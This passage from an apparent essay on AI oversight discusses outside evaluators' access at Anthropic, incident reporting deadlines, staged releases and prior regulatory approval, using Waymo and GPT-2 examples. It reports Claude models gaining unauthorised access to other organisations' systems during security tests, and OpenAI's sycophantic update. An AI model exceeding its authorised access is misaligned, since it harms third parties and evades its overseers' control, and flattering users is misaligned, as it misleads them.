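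Anthropic has since agreed to give outsiders more access. On October 15, it announced that six staff at METR, a third-party evaluator, would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team can, and that it could not veto the analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

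The public can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help competitors. Readers have to trust METR much as airline passengers trust a safety inspector, although METR can only publish its doubts, while an inspector can also ground the plane.

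Outside review can help a company find incidents it has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August, when it came across transcripts it had missed while it was gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator.

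A 15-day reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident helps little if the developer takes seven months to discover it. These incidents also happened during testing, so a regulator that examined models only before their public release could have been too late.

### Releasing in stages, or asking permission first

A staged release, or canarying, gives a new model to a small share of users first. In the invented example, a release to 1% of users would cause 10 harms a week. If people report every harm, engineers recognise the fault in three and a half days and about 9 people are harmed in total instead of 434, which is well worth the short delay.

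If people report only one harm in 100, the same trial takes 50 weeks to produce five reports. The trial still reduces the total from about 930 to 504, but few companies would wait that long. Staged release therefore works best for faults that people notice, or when the provider looks for harm instead of waiting for complaints.

OpenAI's sycophantic update shows how a small trial can mislead a company. Users who tried the update before its full release liked it, and their approval contributed to the mistaken decision to release it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A longer trial that also measured user approval might only have made the company more confident.

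OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, an early language model, so it published the weights in four steps between February and November 2019. It found no strong evidence of misuse during that time. The delay may have been unnecessary, or the smaller versions may not have been capable enough to reveal the danger.

Requiring a regulator's approval would delay benefits for everyone. Suppose a new model saves each of a billion users one more minute a week than the old one. During a four-week review, they would lose about 67 million hours. If the review prevented all 930 harms in the example, that would be about 72,000 hours for each harm prevented, or 36 years of full-time work. That could be worthwhile if the harms were deaths, but not if they were lost files. A real review would also miss some faults, so it would prevent fewer harms. But people often overestimate the time AI saves them, so the loss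 from waiting may be smaller.

Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to more injuries. Waymo's record implies about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in February, and at that rate, stopping the whole service could lead to as many as 12 more injury crashes a week. The real number would be lower, because human drivers wouldn't replace all of the miles Waymo's cars drive without passengers. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of the freeway ban.

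Steven Shladover argued in Scientific American that regulators should approve safety cases before driverless cars enter service, and California now requires this. But Waymo already had permission to use freeways when its cars drove into construction zones. In that case, the power to impose a restriction afterwards did more for safety than the original approval. Requiring approval may also prevent harm that nobody can count, because companies may decide not to launch unsafe services if they expect a refusal.

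Prior approval makes the most sense when a company can't safely learn from the first failure. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing it the next day doesn't help the people already infected. The case for prior approval is even stronger for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. For a slightly better email assistant, a staged release with good reporting would probably provide most of the protection with much less burden.

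California requires new approval when a robotaxi service enters a new kind of situation, such as freeway driving, but not for every software update. A similar rule for LLM products could allow routine improvements without review but require it before an agent may, for example, move money without a person's consent. Such situations would be harder to define than a freeway, because a customer can connect an existing agent to a bank account without the developer changing anything.
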